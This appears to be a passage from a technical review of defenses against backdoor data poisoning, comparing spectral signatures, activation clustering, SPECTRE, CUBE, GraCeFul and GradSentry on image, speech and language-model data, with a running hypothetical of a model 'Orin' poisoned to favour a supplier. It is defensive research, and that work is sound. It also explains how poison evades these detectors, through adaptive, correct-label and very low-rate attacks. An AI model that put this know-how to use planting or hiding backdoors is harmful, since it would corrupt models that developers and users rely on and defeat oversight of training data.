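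The large group's topics included "bad", "dull" and "enough", as expected for negative reviews. In the small group, the signature came first in both topics, followed by words such as "good", "fun" and "funny". Either the signature or the positive words would make a reader suspicious, and reading the reviews confirms the suspicion. One review labeled negative calls its film the "best indie of the year, so far".

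This is an early form of describing clusters in words, but the words only labelled groups already found by clustering the activations. The summary also worked because the attacker had repeated an unusual string in every review, and the documents about Orin have no such string. If a method did group these documents, their topic words might be "Orin", "Halden" and "supplier", which would fit a set of honest product reviews just as well. The documents share a claim about how Orin behaves, which a list of frequent words can't express.

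### Combining the two classic methods

Activation clustering is used to decide whether a class is poisoned, which spectral signatures don't do, but it gives every example in a cluster the same label instead of ranking them individually. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines the two methods. Each example gets a number from 0 to 1 for how high its spectral score ranks within its class, and a 1 if clustering flags it or a 0 if not. The fused score is the average of these two numbers.

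K-means splits clean classes too, so the smaller group counts as poison only if it makes up at most 35% of its class.

Tamang tested the method on small chest X-rays, labelled as pneumonia or normal, and on CIFAR-10, with a bright square as the trigger. AUROC in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second column is calculated from Tamang's formula for the share of poisoned examples in the target class.

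| Data and share of the whole training set poisoned | ε in the target class | Spectral AUROC | Poison that clustering caught | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

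In the first five rows, the fused score beats the spectral score alone. The clustering flag raises the fused scores of poisoned images whose spectral scores are unremarkable, and the spectral score still ranks the images that clustering missed. It is unclear whether fusion improves on clustering alone, because Tamang did not compare them on the same measure, and clustering already caught almost all the poisoned X-rays.

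Both methods fail in the last row, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked test images. Half of the target class was poison, so even a perfect split would have exceeded the 35% guard, and clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs. Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but it may come from how the score is calculated. The score is measured from the class average, which lies halfway between the two groups when they are equally large, so clean and poisoned images score about the same. This would also explain why the spectral column falls steadily as ε rises.

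Another way to combine the methods is to flag only the examples that both pick out. Tamang also tried this, counting an example as spectrally suspicious if it ranked in the top 10% of its class. In one X-ray run, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, but requiring both methods to agree cut the number caught to 145. The class had 1,449 images, so the top 10% could include only about 145, however good the ranking was. *SCRUB-FL* instead treats an example as suspicious if either method flags it, which should miss less poison but includes the false alarms of both.

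Tamang also ran the detector on data with no poison. On the X-rays, clustering raised no false alarms in five runs. On CIFAR-10 it raised none in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so each count could come from a single class whose smaller group, at 34.6% or 30.0% of the class, fell below the guard. The five runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has not found out why two of them flagged clean images.

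## When do poisoned and clean examples fail to separate?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that the poisoned examples of a class lie apart from the clean ones in some representation that the defender can compute. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) state this assumption for a network trained on the suspect data: poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the class that the attacker targets, and the examples in every other class form a single cluster. The defender needs the separate clusters to pick out the poison, and the single clusters to avoid false alarms in clean classes.

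Clustering can fail to separate poisoned from clean examples when there is too little poison or when the clean data vary more than the poison does. The two groups may still lie apart in these cases, and a better search can find the gap. There may be hardly any gap when the poison has correct labels or when an attacker has built it to resemble clean data.

### Too little poison

The direction v points toward the poison only while the poison adds more variance than the clean examples have in other directions, so detection should get much worse quickly as the amount of poison shrinks. Hayase and colleagues found this when they tested correctly labelled poison on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned images in one test, 1 of 125 in another, and none of 62 in a third. The attack with 62 images still succeeded 86% of the time.

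The defense can help the attacker. When 125 images carried a one-pixel mark, attack success rose from 63% to 83% after the removal step. The method removes a fixed number of images, and here it removed clean ones, which raised the poison's share of the class.

However, the 125 correctly labelled images did lie apart from the clean ones. Hayase and colleagues caught all 125 by rescaling the representations before looking for outliers.

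### Clean data that vary more than the poison

A made-up example shows why rescaling helps. Suppose the clean pictures in a cat class have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps from indoor to outdoor scenes, and a variance of 1 in the direction of the poison. The poison makes up 5% of the class and lies 10 units from the clean pictures. It raises the variance in its own direction to 5.75, far below 100, so v points from indoors to outdoors and the method removes cat pictures with unusual backgrounds. Rescaling divides each direction by the clean pictures' standard deviation in that direction. The clean variance becomes 1 everywhere, while the total variance in the poison's direction stays at 5.75, so v points toward the poison.

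This rescaling is called whitening, and it requires the covariance of the clean examples, which the defender doesn't know. Using the covariance of the whole class wouldn't help, because it would divide 5.75 by 5.75 and leave every direction with a variance of 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows mathematically that after ordinary whitening, the top direction is equally likely to point any way.

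SPECTRE, the defense that Hayase and colleagues proposed, gets around this with robust statistics. Its steps are:

1. Keep only the k directions in which the class varies most.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples with a robust estimator, one whose answer a small share of planted examples can change only slightly.
3. Whiten the class by replacing each vector h with Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
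4. Score each example by its distance from the center, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary a lot.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

With SPECTRE, the defender scores the examples in every class using several values of k, picks the class and k with the highest average score, and removes examples from that class alone. This avoids discarding images from all ten classes, but the defender must still guess ε and assume that the attacker targeted a single class.

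The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 before any defense and after retraining on the filtered data. In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image has only one of those pixels, which spreads the poison's variance over several directions.

| Mark | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
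| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Faint stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

The robust estimate accounts for much of the gain. Using it instead of ordinary whitening in the same pipeline raised the number of images caught from 203 to 249 of 250 for a one-pixel mark, and from 0 to 124 of 125 for a version of the stripe attack with two patterns.

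As with the spectral lemma, the mathematical guarantee behind the estimator doesn't cover these tests. It assumes bell-shaped clean data and a number of examples that grows as d²/ε². Even for d = 20 dimensions and ε = 5%, d²/ε² is 160,000, far more examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains.

Other teams have had mixed results with SPECTRE. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that it caught at least 96% of the poison in six ordinary attacks and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images. On German road signs, it caught none of the poison in three of four ordinary attacks. Spectral signatures caught 71% to 98% in those three but discarded about 18% of the clean images. SPECTRE removes examples from only one class, and it may have picked the wrong one. A wrong choice of class can't explain all its failures, because *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a test in which SPECTRE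 examined only the attacked class and separated the poison in a set of house-number photographs but not in CIFAR-10.

### Poison with a correct label

Training amplifies the trigger in a correctly labelled image more when the image is harder to classify. Hayase and colleagues tested correctly labelled poisoned images that had been altered to be hard to recognize, so the network came to rely on the trigger, a mark in their corners. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine versions of that attack.

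Khaddaj and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoned pictures at the same poison rate: pictures altered to be hard to recognize, and pictures unaltered apart from the trigger. They filtered the training data with spectral signatures and retrained the network. With the altered pictures, the retrained network classified 85.6% of triggered test pictures correctly, about the same as its accuracy on ordinary pictures. With the unaltered pictures, it classified 82.7% correctly, falling to 71.9% at twice the poison rate.

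The attack in *Checkerboard* (2026) adds a faint pattern to images and keeps their labels correct. Spectral signatures caught none of its poison on CIFAR-10 while discarding 15% of the clean images. Discarding 15% of the images at random would have caught about 15% of the poison, so the poisoned images must have had lower outlier scores than typical clean ones. SCAn, a statistical test for whether a class is a mixture of two groups, gave the attacked class a score of 0.48, far below its alarm threshold of 7.39.

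Correct labels don't always hide poisoned examples, though. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports detecting Witches' Brew, another attack that leaves labels correct.

### Poison built to resemble clean data

Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can prevent separation. They consider two explanations for why poisoned and clean examples normally separate. The trigger signal may be overpowering, as Tran and colleagues described, or the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognizes real objects. They designed two attacks that keep the network from relying on the trigger alone and make the poisoned images less alike.

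The next table gives the share of poisoned images that each defense removed from CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 images with the attacker's label, about 3% of the target class.

| Attack | Success without defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint overlay | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
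| Correct labels | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Adaptive overlay | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Spectral signatures also removed 4.5% of the clean images in the last two rows, so they detected poisoned images only somewhat better than chance. After retraining, the adaptive overlay still worked at least 62% of the time and the adaptive patch at least 93%, whichever defense the team used.

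Qi and colleagues confirmed that the gap had narrowed by calculating silhouette scores for the representations. They used the true division into poisoned and clean images, which a real defender wouldn't know. The ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09. A classifier that the team trained on the true division could still partly separate the groups.

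The attacks also have limits. Concealment weakened considerably as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison on a different network, VGG-16. The adaptive overlay worked less often than the ordinary one, and strengthening its concealment reduced its success further.

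Later defenses have recovered some of the lost ground:

- Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, create a difference instead of waiting for one to appear. They train a network on the suspect data together with a small trusted set whose labels they have scrambled. The scrambled labels stop the network from learning what real objects look like, but they leave the link between trigger and label intact. The examples whose labels the network can still predict are the suspects. On CIFAR-10 this takes between 250 and 2,000 trusted images. *Checkerboard* also defeats this defense.
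- *FLARE* (2024) combines small differences from all of a network's hidden layers. It caught 92% of the adaptive patch poison and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images. But this test used a poison rate of 10%, more than thirty times the rate of mislabelled images in the original attack and well into the range where concealment had already weakened.
- *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports strong results against the adaptive overlay.
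- *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) steers poisoned and clean features into different branches of the network during training. Against a different attack, which directly pushes poisoned features toward clean ones, it cut attack success from 81% to 2%. That attack was not very stealthy, since the undefended network's accuracy on ordinary images was only 76%, compared with 90% under the defense.

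### Is a backdoor different from a natural feature?

Better defenses replace one assumption with another, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. Their core argument can be illustrated with two datasets that contain exactly the same pictures of cats in hats. An attacker planted the hats in one dataset, while in the other the owners happened to photograph their cats that way. Any detector that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

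Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples, such as the hats and tennis balls described earlier, rather than a theorem. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small. Detection can still work if the defender makes some assumptions about the attack.

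The argument holds for a detector that uses only the data and makes no assumptions. It doesn't show that real attacks look natural. For example, a yellow square that appears only in mislabelled pictures is unlikely to arise by chance. A defender may also have information that the argument leaves out, such as a reference corpus of data believed to be clean or knowledge of where each example came from.

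Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) measure how strongly a network favors the given label on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. Specifically, they assume that at one chosen k, usually half the number of poisoned examples, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs equally often. They reason that a successful attack must raise the trigger's g from low to high, so g must rise steeply at some k.

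This reasoning has a gap, because "somewhere" may not be at the chosen k. The problem occurred in one of the eight test attacks. Half of the poison was enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The measure identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 for the other seven attacks. Training on smaller subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99, but the team discovered the problem by using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't have.

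A planted trigger can be strong without being stronger than every natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues respond that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one. But the attacker knows about the planted trigger and can still use it, and removing examples with the natural feature may discard useful data.

The defense estimates how much each training example affects the network's output on every other one, then searches for groups whose members strongly support one another. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that carry the trigger, so higher is better. A network with no backdoor would score about 86%.

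| Poison | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, hard pictures, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

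The assumption works well here, but the estimates required training 100,000 networks for each attack. SPECTRE's result in the first row is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect results in the tests by Hayase and colleagues. The two teams used different networks, and it is unclear what else might explain the difference.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin et al., 2023) also groups examples by their effect on training instead of their distance in a representation. The method assumes that training on poison does not improve a network's accuracy on clean data. In the paper's own tests, attack success fell below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method, it restored accuracy to at least 82% for seven of the eight attacks, but only to 71% for the unaltered pictures in the last row. Poison with correct labels can violate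 the method's assumption, because training on it may also improve accuracy on clean pictures.

### Leaving the labels out

A defender can also change the representation. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) did this for a system that recognizes one-second voice commands. They poisoned 10% of the clips in a large class of miscellaneous words by adding a quiet clap and labelling the clips "left".

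| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on the test set | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 86.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Random removal | 99.51% | 86.03% | 29.78% | 30.04% |
| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 85.28% | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51% | 70.84% | 70.27% | 43.29% |
| Clustering without labels | 0.25% | 91.37% | 99.72% | 5.50% |
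| Perfect filter | 0.25% | 94.89% | 100% | 0% |

Attack success is the share of miscellaneous words with a clap that the system classifies as "left". Every miscellaneous word in the test set, a twelfth of the total, has the clap added, so a working backdoor lowers accuracy by about eight points even if the system handles everything else normally. Filtering with spectral signatures lowered accuracy by another 16 points, presumably because it discarded about 35,000 clean clips. It also left about 1,600 poisoned clips in place, and Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough for the attack to succeed often.

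This was an unusual test for the classic methods because most of the clips in the attacked class were poisoned. The attack added 5,407 poisoned clips to 3,577 clean ones, so ε was about 60%. A rule that treats the smaller group as poison would flag the clean clips, which may be why activation clustering removed a larger share of clean clips than of poisoned ones. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the large share of poison was a problem, and that a quiet sound laid over speech is harder to detect than a patch that replaces part of a picture.

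Their alternative trains a network on the suspect clips without labels. Two copies of the network receive the same clip with different noise and echo, and one copy learns to match the other's output. Clips that sound alike end up close together in the network's representation. The team then sorts all the clips into 1,000 clusters, regardless of class, and discards any clip whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. They refine the representation using the remaining labels and cluster again.

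This defense requires poisoned clips to stay close to the miscellaneous words they came from, where their label is outvoted. They don't have to lie apart from the clean clips in "left". When the team raised the clap from 10% to 50% of its full volume, the defense removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The loud clap probably made the poisoned clips form their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. Poison with correct labels should also get through, because its labels would match those of its neighbors.

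*Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also learns representations without labels, but then clusters each class separately, as activation clustering does. It reports better results than two common defenses, so representations learned without labels can also help compare examples within a class.

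## Do these methods carry over to language-model training data?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine a trained classifier one class at a time. A developer checking text for a language model usually has no classes to work with and, before training, no activations either.

In most fine-tuning data, the closest thing to a label is a free-form answer that may occur only once, and pretraining documents have no labels at all. Because the data isn't divided into classes, each poisoned example is mixed in with far more clean data, and more varied data, than a poisoned image is within its class.

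A language model also produces a vector for every token, so the defender has to reduce each document to one vector, for example by averaging the token vectors or keeping the last one. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The gibberish would probably dominate an average, but one sentence about Orin in a long article would hardly change it.

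The poison fraction is also much lower. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, it was 0.00016%. At that fraction, the rule of thumb for spectral signatures would require the clean and poisoned groups to be about 790σ apart, assuming that documents in both groups are about equally long. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus, so even an attacker who rewrote every article would fall far short of the few percent that the classic methods need.

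The classic methods require training the model twice, which takes little compute for a CIFAR-10 network. For a large language model, the defender would have to pretrain the model, search its activations, remove the suspected examples and pretrain again.

### Hidden states, embeddings and gradients

A defender can choose among three main representations of a text. Hidden states are the activations of a language model's internal layers.

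| Representation | What it could reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of a model trained on the suspect data | Features the model learned from the poison, such as a trigger | A training run, then a pass over every document |
| Embeddings from a general-purpose encoder | Unusual topics, wording or style | A pass over every document with a small model |
| Gradient of each example | How training on the example would change the model | A forward and a backward pass for every document, and a lot of storage |

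An example's gradient contains one number per parameter, which shows how quickly the model's error on that example rises or falls as the parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Two texts that look unrelated can have similar gradients if they push the model toward the same behavior. A defender can calculate these gradients before training on the suspect data.

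Calculating full gradients for a corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. The model reads each example in a forward pass and calculates the gradient in a backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much computation. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced this by running the backward pass through only the last four blocks of layers and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. But every document still needs a forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of training on it. Calculating the gradients with a smaller model would take less computation, but it lowered the quality too much in their tests.

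Embeddings take much less compute, but poison that reads like ordinary text may not stand out in them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to find poison from the text alone. It reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Three text anomaly detectors examined the instructions, the responses or both, and flagged the most unusual 2%. In most set-ups they found no poison, and the best F1 score was 0.378.

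### CUBE: clustering the hidden states of a small model

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, adapted the idea of activation clustering to text classifiers. Their method, CUBE, has four steps:

1. Train a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on the suspect data.
2. Record its last hidden state for each example and reduce it to ten numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighboring points close together.
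3. Cluster the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones.
4. Keep the largest cluster in each class and discard everything else.

HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so unlike k-means it doesn't have to split a compact class in two. The decision rule assumes that poisoned examples are a minority and that the clean examples of a class form one cluster.

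Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of three datasets, using four kinds of trigger, and trained a BERT-base classifier on the examples left after filtering. Each cell below gives attack success without a defense, then with CUBE, and in brackets after removing exactly the poisoned examples.

| Trigger | Movie reviews | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 16% (12%) | 100% → 100% (8%) | 100% → 1% (1%) |
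| A fixed sentence | 100% → 24% (15%) | 100% → 5% (8%) | 100% → 1% (1%) |
| A sentence structure | 86% → 46% (32%) | 98% → 10% (8%) | 98% → 6% (5%) |
| A writing style | 77% → 22% (29%) | 70% → 6% (4%) | 82% → 5% (5%) |

The bracketed figures are above zero because rewriting a sentence sometimes misleads even a clean classifier. CUBE comes close to this limit in most cells, including the last two rows, where the poisoned examples need not share any words. Four other defenses that look for suspicious words left the sentence-structure attack on movie reviews at 88% or higher. CUBE failed completely on rare words in the hate-speech data. Cui and colleagues don't explain this failure, but HDBSCAN may have put the poisoned examples in the same cluster as most of the clean ones.

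All of these tests used classifiers, so CUBE could still use classes, and the 10% poisoning rate was high. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports tests on the same movie reviews at a 0.3% poisoning rate. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by at most six percentage points, and the strongest attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) then tested CUBE on Llama-2-7B, a model that generates text, in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. With 10% of the data poisoned, CUBE caught every poisoned example in all twelve tests, but its F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.70 imply that it also discarded between a tenth and two thirds of the clean ones. Wu and colleagues plotted the hidden states for one dataset and found that the clean examples formed two distant clusters. A rule that keeps only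 the largest cluster discards clean data whenever this happens.

### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues proposed GraCeFul, which clusters gradients instead and doesn't require training on the suspect data first. The steps are:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient of the model's output layer, the last layer, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix with a row for each token.
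2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, from slowly varying (low-frequency) to rapidly varying ones.
3. Keep the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies, and reduce it to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Split the examples into two groups with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
5. Discard the smaller group.

The reasoning is that a backdoor maps many different inputs to one response, which is a simpler pattern than answering each question correctly. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that networks learn the low-frequency part of a backdoor faster. But it isn't obvious why frequency should matter within this matrix, because the order of its rows comes from how the tokenizer numbers its vocabulary.

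The tests covered four question-answering datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, at a 10% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or a pair of words placed in different parts of the prompt. Every poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click a malicious link.

GraCeFul caught at least 97.8% of the poisoned examples on three of the datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. The recall and F1 scores imply that it flagged no clean examples. Attack success fell to zero on all four datasets, even though around 40 poisoned examples remained in WebQA. K-means worked as well as hierarchical clustering, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the gradients rather than the clustering algorithm. The choice of layer also mattered, since the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time when GraCeFul used gradients from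 the first layer.

GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter one dataset of 5,000 examples, while CUBE took 114 minutes and ordinary fine-tuning took 252. Storage would be a bigger problem at scale. For Llama-2-7B, the part of each gradient that GraCeFul keeps before PCA contains about two million numbers. Storing these for Orin's million documents would take roughly eight terabytes.

### GradSentry: scoring each gradient alone

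Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) abandoned clustering in *GradSentry* because it needs enough examples to form reliable groups, it can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or in the majority, and comparing examples with one another takes much more computation as the dataset grows.

GradSentry also starts from the gradient of the output layer, but it keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns. It then calculates the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, which measure how much of the gradient lies in each of 16 directions. Dividing each value by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the example's score is its normalized spectral entropy:

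H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. With only four directions, for example, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give a score of 0.12, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.92. (The divisor would then be log 4.)

Spectral signatures also use singular values, but compute them from a whole class of examples rather than from one example's gradient, as GradSentry does. GradSentry uses the rest of the dataset only to set the threshold. It looks for two peaks in the distribution of all the scores and puts the threshold in the valley between them. If it can't find two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

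Zhao and colleagues repeated the four question-answering tests on Llama-2-7B and added a fourth trigger, a biblical writing style. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. On three datasets it flagged fewer than 1% of the clean examples, but on WebQA its F1 scores of about 0.7 imply that it flagged 8% to 10%. When the team varied the poison from 1% to 90% of the data, GradSentry caught all of it. Above 50%, its average F1 was 0.99, while CUBE's and GraCeFul's fell to 0.5 or less, as expected of methods that treat the majority as clean.

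The team also ran all three methods on data with no poison. The table gives the share of clean examples that each one would have discarded.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul discarded almost half of WebQA when the dataset contained no poison, although it had flagged no clean examples in poisoned data. It always splits the data into two groups and drops the smaller one, so it has the same weakness as k-means on a clean class. GradSentry does better, but its false-alarm rate varies widely with the data. In a corpus of a million documents, a rate of 0.06% would produce about 600 false alarms, and a rate of 10.6% about 106,000.

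According to Zhao and colleagues, poisoned examples score higher because they have to preserve the model's normal behavior and also teach the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. A simpler explanation may be that GradSentry is detecting long answers. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, so with five tokens it has at most five nonzero singular values. The correct answers in these datasets average about five tokens. If only the answer counts toward the model's error, a five-token answer can't score above log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. The added invitation to click a link more than doubles the answer's length and raises this limit above 0.8. Answer length would also explain the false alarms on WebQA, where the correct answer is often a list.

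Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by padding the poisoned questions and answers with ordinary text, but the detector still caught all of them. The padded answers kept the same malicious ending, though, so the test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. The team also notes that poison optimized directly for low entropy would be a harder test.

### Insecure code with no trigger

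All of those attacks pair a trigger with a fixed response. Improta instead paired ordinary task descriptions with insecure code, using no trigger or fixed response. The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned. The three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, each have an encoder that reads the description and a decoder that writes the code. Improta calculated spectral scores from the encoder's output.

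The next table gives precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned. A detector that flagged examples at random would have a precision equal to the value in the first column.

| Poison share | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% |

Spectral signatures did two to three times better than chance on CodeT5+, but no better than chance on CodeBERT and only slightly better on AST-T5 at the highest poisoning rate. The best result, on CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning, caught only a quarter of the poisoned examples, for an F1 of 0.34. This was partly because the method flagged about 120 examples in nearly every test, while at 20% there were 240 poisoned examples. On clean data, it flagged 10% of the examples for all three models.

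Activation clustering was less stable. Improta tried two ways of reducing the activations and two clustering algorithms. On clean data for CodeT5+, one combination wrongly flagged 1% of the examples as poison, while another flagged 61%. No combination was best in every case. Semgrep, a program that checks code for known security flaws without using model representations, did better than either method. Its F1 rose from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%.

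The models and dataset were small. Improta also measured how closely the generated code matched reference code, but not how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code, so it is unclear whether the models had learned the poison well enough for this to be a fair test of the methods. The poisoned descriptions were ordinary, so the encoder may have represented them much like clean ones.

### Starting from a known bad output

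A defender can use gradients to detect this kind of poison better if they already have examples of the harm it does. Reddy and colleagues used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers. They compared the insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model (chance would be 50%) and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

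Other studies also trace bad outputs back to training data:

- *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a search for 5% poison among 5,000 instruction-following examples, starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor. Methods that compare ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that uses gradients of the model's representations found the poison almost perfectly.
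- *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks examples by their influence on models that summarize text. With 10% of the data poisoned to make a model called BART write toxic summaries, the top fifth of the ranking contained 83% of the poison.

Reddy and colleagues' approach could suit a developer who already suspects something specific. If the developer of Orin suspected Halden, they could write some answers that favor Halden and look for documents with similar gradients. But clustering is supposed to find poison that nobody knew to look for, which this approach cannot do.

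### Spectral scores for examples in a prompt

Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, applied spectral scores to in-context learning, in which a model imitates a few labelled examples in its prompt without any training. The examples were tweets about a respiratory virus, labelled by sentiment. Jhuma and Faisal altered the tweets by swapping in synonyms or adding "not", encoded them with a general-purpose sentence encoder, and flagged those that lay farthest along the top singular direction.

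The paper concludes that the defense works, but its design can't show this. The method flagged 874 of the 50,285 tweets whether the paper counted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them as poisoned. The reported detection rates, which fall from 6.95% to 1.74%, are 874 divided by the number of tweets counted as poisoned. This calculation treats every flagged tweet as poisoned, and the paper gives no count of false alarms. Even taken at face value, the rates mean that the defense left at least 93% of the poisoned tweets in place.

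The evidence that the attack did any harm is just as weak. Jhuma and Faisal used a placeholder function to simulate the language model's predictions. Accuracy was 33% before the attack and 37% after it, and 67% of the predictions changed. Random guessing among three labels would give about 33% accuracy, and two independent guesses would differ about 67% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about spectral scores on text, and none about training data.

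### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The good results for CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry all come from fine-tuning data poisoned with a trigger, at poison rates of 1% or more. Improta's tests, which had no trigger, and those of Reddy and colleagues also used fine-tuning data. None of these studies searched a pretraining corpus for planted documents, and Zhao and colleagues say that applying GradSentry to pretraining needs further investigation.

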